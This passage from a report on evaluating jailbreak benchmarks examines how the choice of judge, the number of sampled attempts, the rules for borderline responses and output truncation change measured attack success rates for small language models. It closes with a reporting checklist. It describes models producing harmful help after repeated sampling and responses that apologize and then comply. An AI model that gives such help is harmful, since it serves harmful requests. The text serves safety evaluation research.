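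Some models rank in a different order in the two surveys. Llama 3.2 3B did better than MiniCPM3 4B in Yi and colleagues' survey (4.7% against 14.1%) but worse in Wang and colleagues' (27.1% against 15.7%). The second difference is only eight questions and could be due to chance.

The number of attempts can change a rate as much as the choice of judge. If each response has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in *K* attempts is:

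*1 − (1 − p)^K*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* collected 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of the 50 unchanged requests. With one response per request, there had been no successes under any of the judges. With 100, the success rate was 100% by the keyword rule, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the instructed model. An informal manual review put it at about 42%.

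More attempts also increase the chance that the judge makes a mistake. If a judge mislabels 1% of safe responses as harmful and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of mislabelling at least one of 100 safe responses.

### Empty, partial and half-refused responses

Studies also differ in their rules for borderline responses. Suppose a small model receives 100 harmful prompts. It refuses 40, gives full help on 20 and partial help on 10, refuses and then helps on 10, produces garbled text for 15 and returns nothing for 5. The table shows the attack success rate under four sets of rules, assuming that only the refusals contain an apology.

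| Rules | Empty output | Partial help | Refusal, then help | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Success | Success | Refusal | 50% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Safe, with a separate label | Success if it advances the harmful aim | Success | 40% |
| Cao and colleagues | Incoherent | Compliance, even with disclaimers | Fits both refusal and compliance | 30–40% |
| StrongREJECT score | Not a success | Success only if the score is above 0.5 | Zero if the judge marks a refusal | 20–40% |

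The same responses can therefore produce any rate from 20% to 50%. The keyword rule wrongly counts 20 garbled or empty responses among its 50 successes, and it misses the 10 responses that apologize before helping. The second error is a realistic problem, because Wang and colleagues often saw models trained with DPO apologize before helping.

Cao and colleagues tell their judge to choose exactly one label but don't say which label applies when a response contains both a refusal and substantive help. Adding one sentence to the instructions would fix this. Generic text that gives the reader nothing to act on counts as deflection under their rules, so a repeated platitude would not raise the compliance rate.

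Whether a label counts as a refusal can reverse a finding. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared how models responded to harmful requests after retrieving a web page in English or in translation. Commercial models refused 49.1% of the time with English pages and 43.2% with translated pages, but another 9.0% of responses to translated pages cited difficulty with the language. If those responses counted as refusals, the rate would rise to 52.2% instead of falling. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals fell from 21.6% to 14.1%, and including the 3.0% of responses that cited language would make the fall smaller but not reverse it.

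The result also depends on how much of a response the judge receives. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) capped responses at 768 tokens, which cut off more responses in languages other than English because their scripts need more tokens. A truncated answer tends to be less specific and convincing, which lowers its harmfulness score. A refusal usually comes in the first few sentences, so the cap rarely removes it.

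Models that reason before answering raise a similar problem. Cao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and judged only its final answer, or the whole output if the reasoning never ended. After fine-tuning on instruction-style data, the model almost stopped reasoning, so the judges were no longer comparing the same kind of text. The researchers therefore left the model out of their main results.

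### The minimum a report on a small model needs

A report on a small model needs at least six labels: full help with a harmful request, partial help, refusal, deflection, incoherent text and empty output. It also needs a separate mark for responses that begin with a refusal but then give help. Readers can then apply their own rule to borderline cases, and they won't mistake a model's failure to understand a request for caution.

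The labels are useful only if the report also gives these figures and settings:

- the number of responses with each label, for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts of similar wording and length
- the number of separate questions, a 95% interval for each main rate and the label for every question
- the number of responses per prompt, and whether the rate counts responses or prompts with at least one success
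- the exact model version, including any quantization, with its chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and output limit
- the judge's name, version, instructions and success threshold
- the judge's agreement with people on responses from the tested model, reported separately for each label

The last item takes the most work, but people don't have to read every response. If they check 100 randomly chosen responses that the judge called incoherent and agree with the label on 90, the estimated agreement rate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. They could use a second sample, from the responses labeled harmful, to estimate how many are loops or repeated questions. They would also need to check some responses labeled as refusals, because help that follows an apology is easy to miss.
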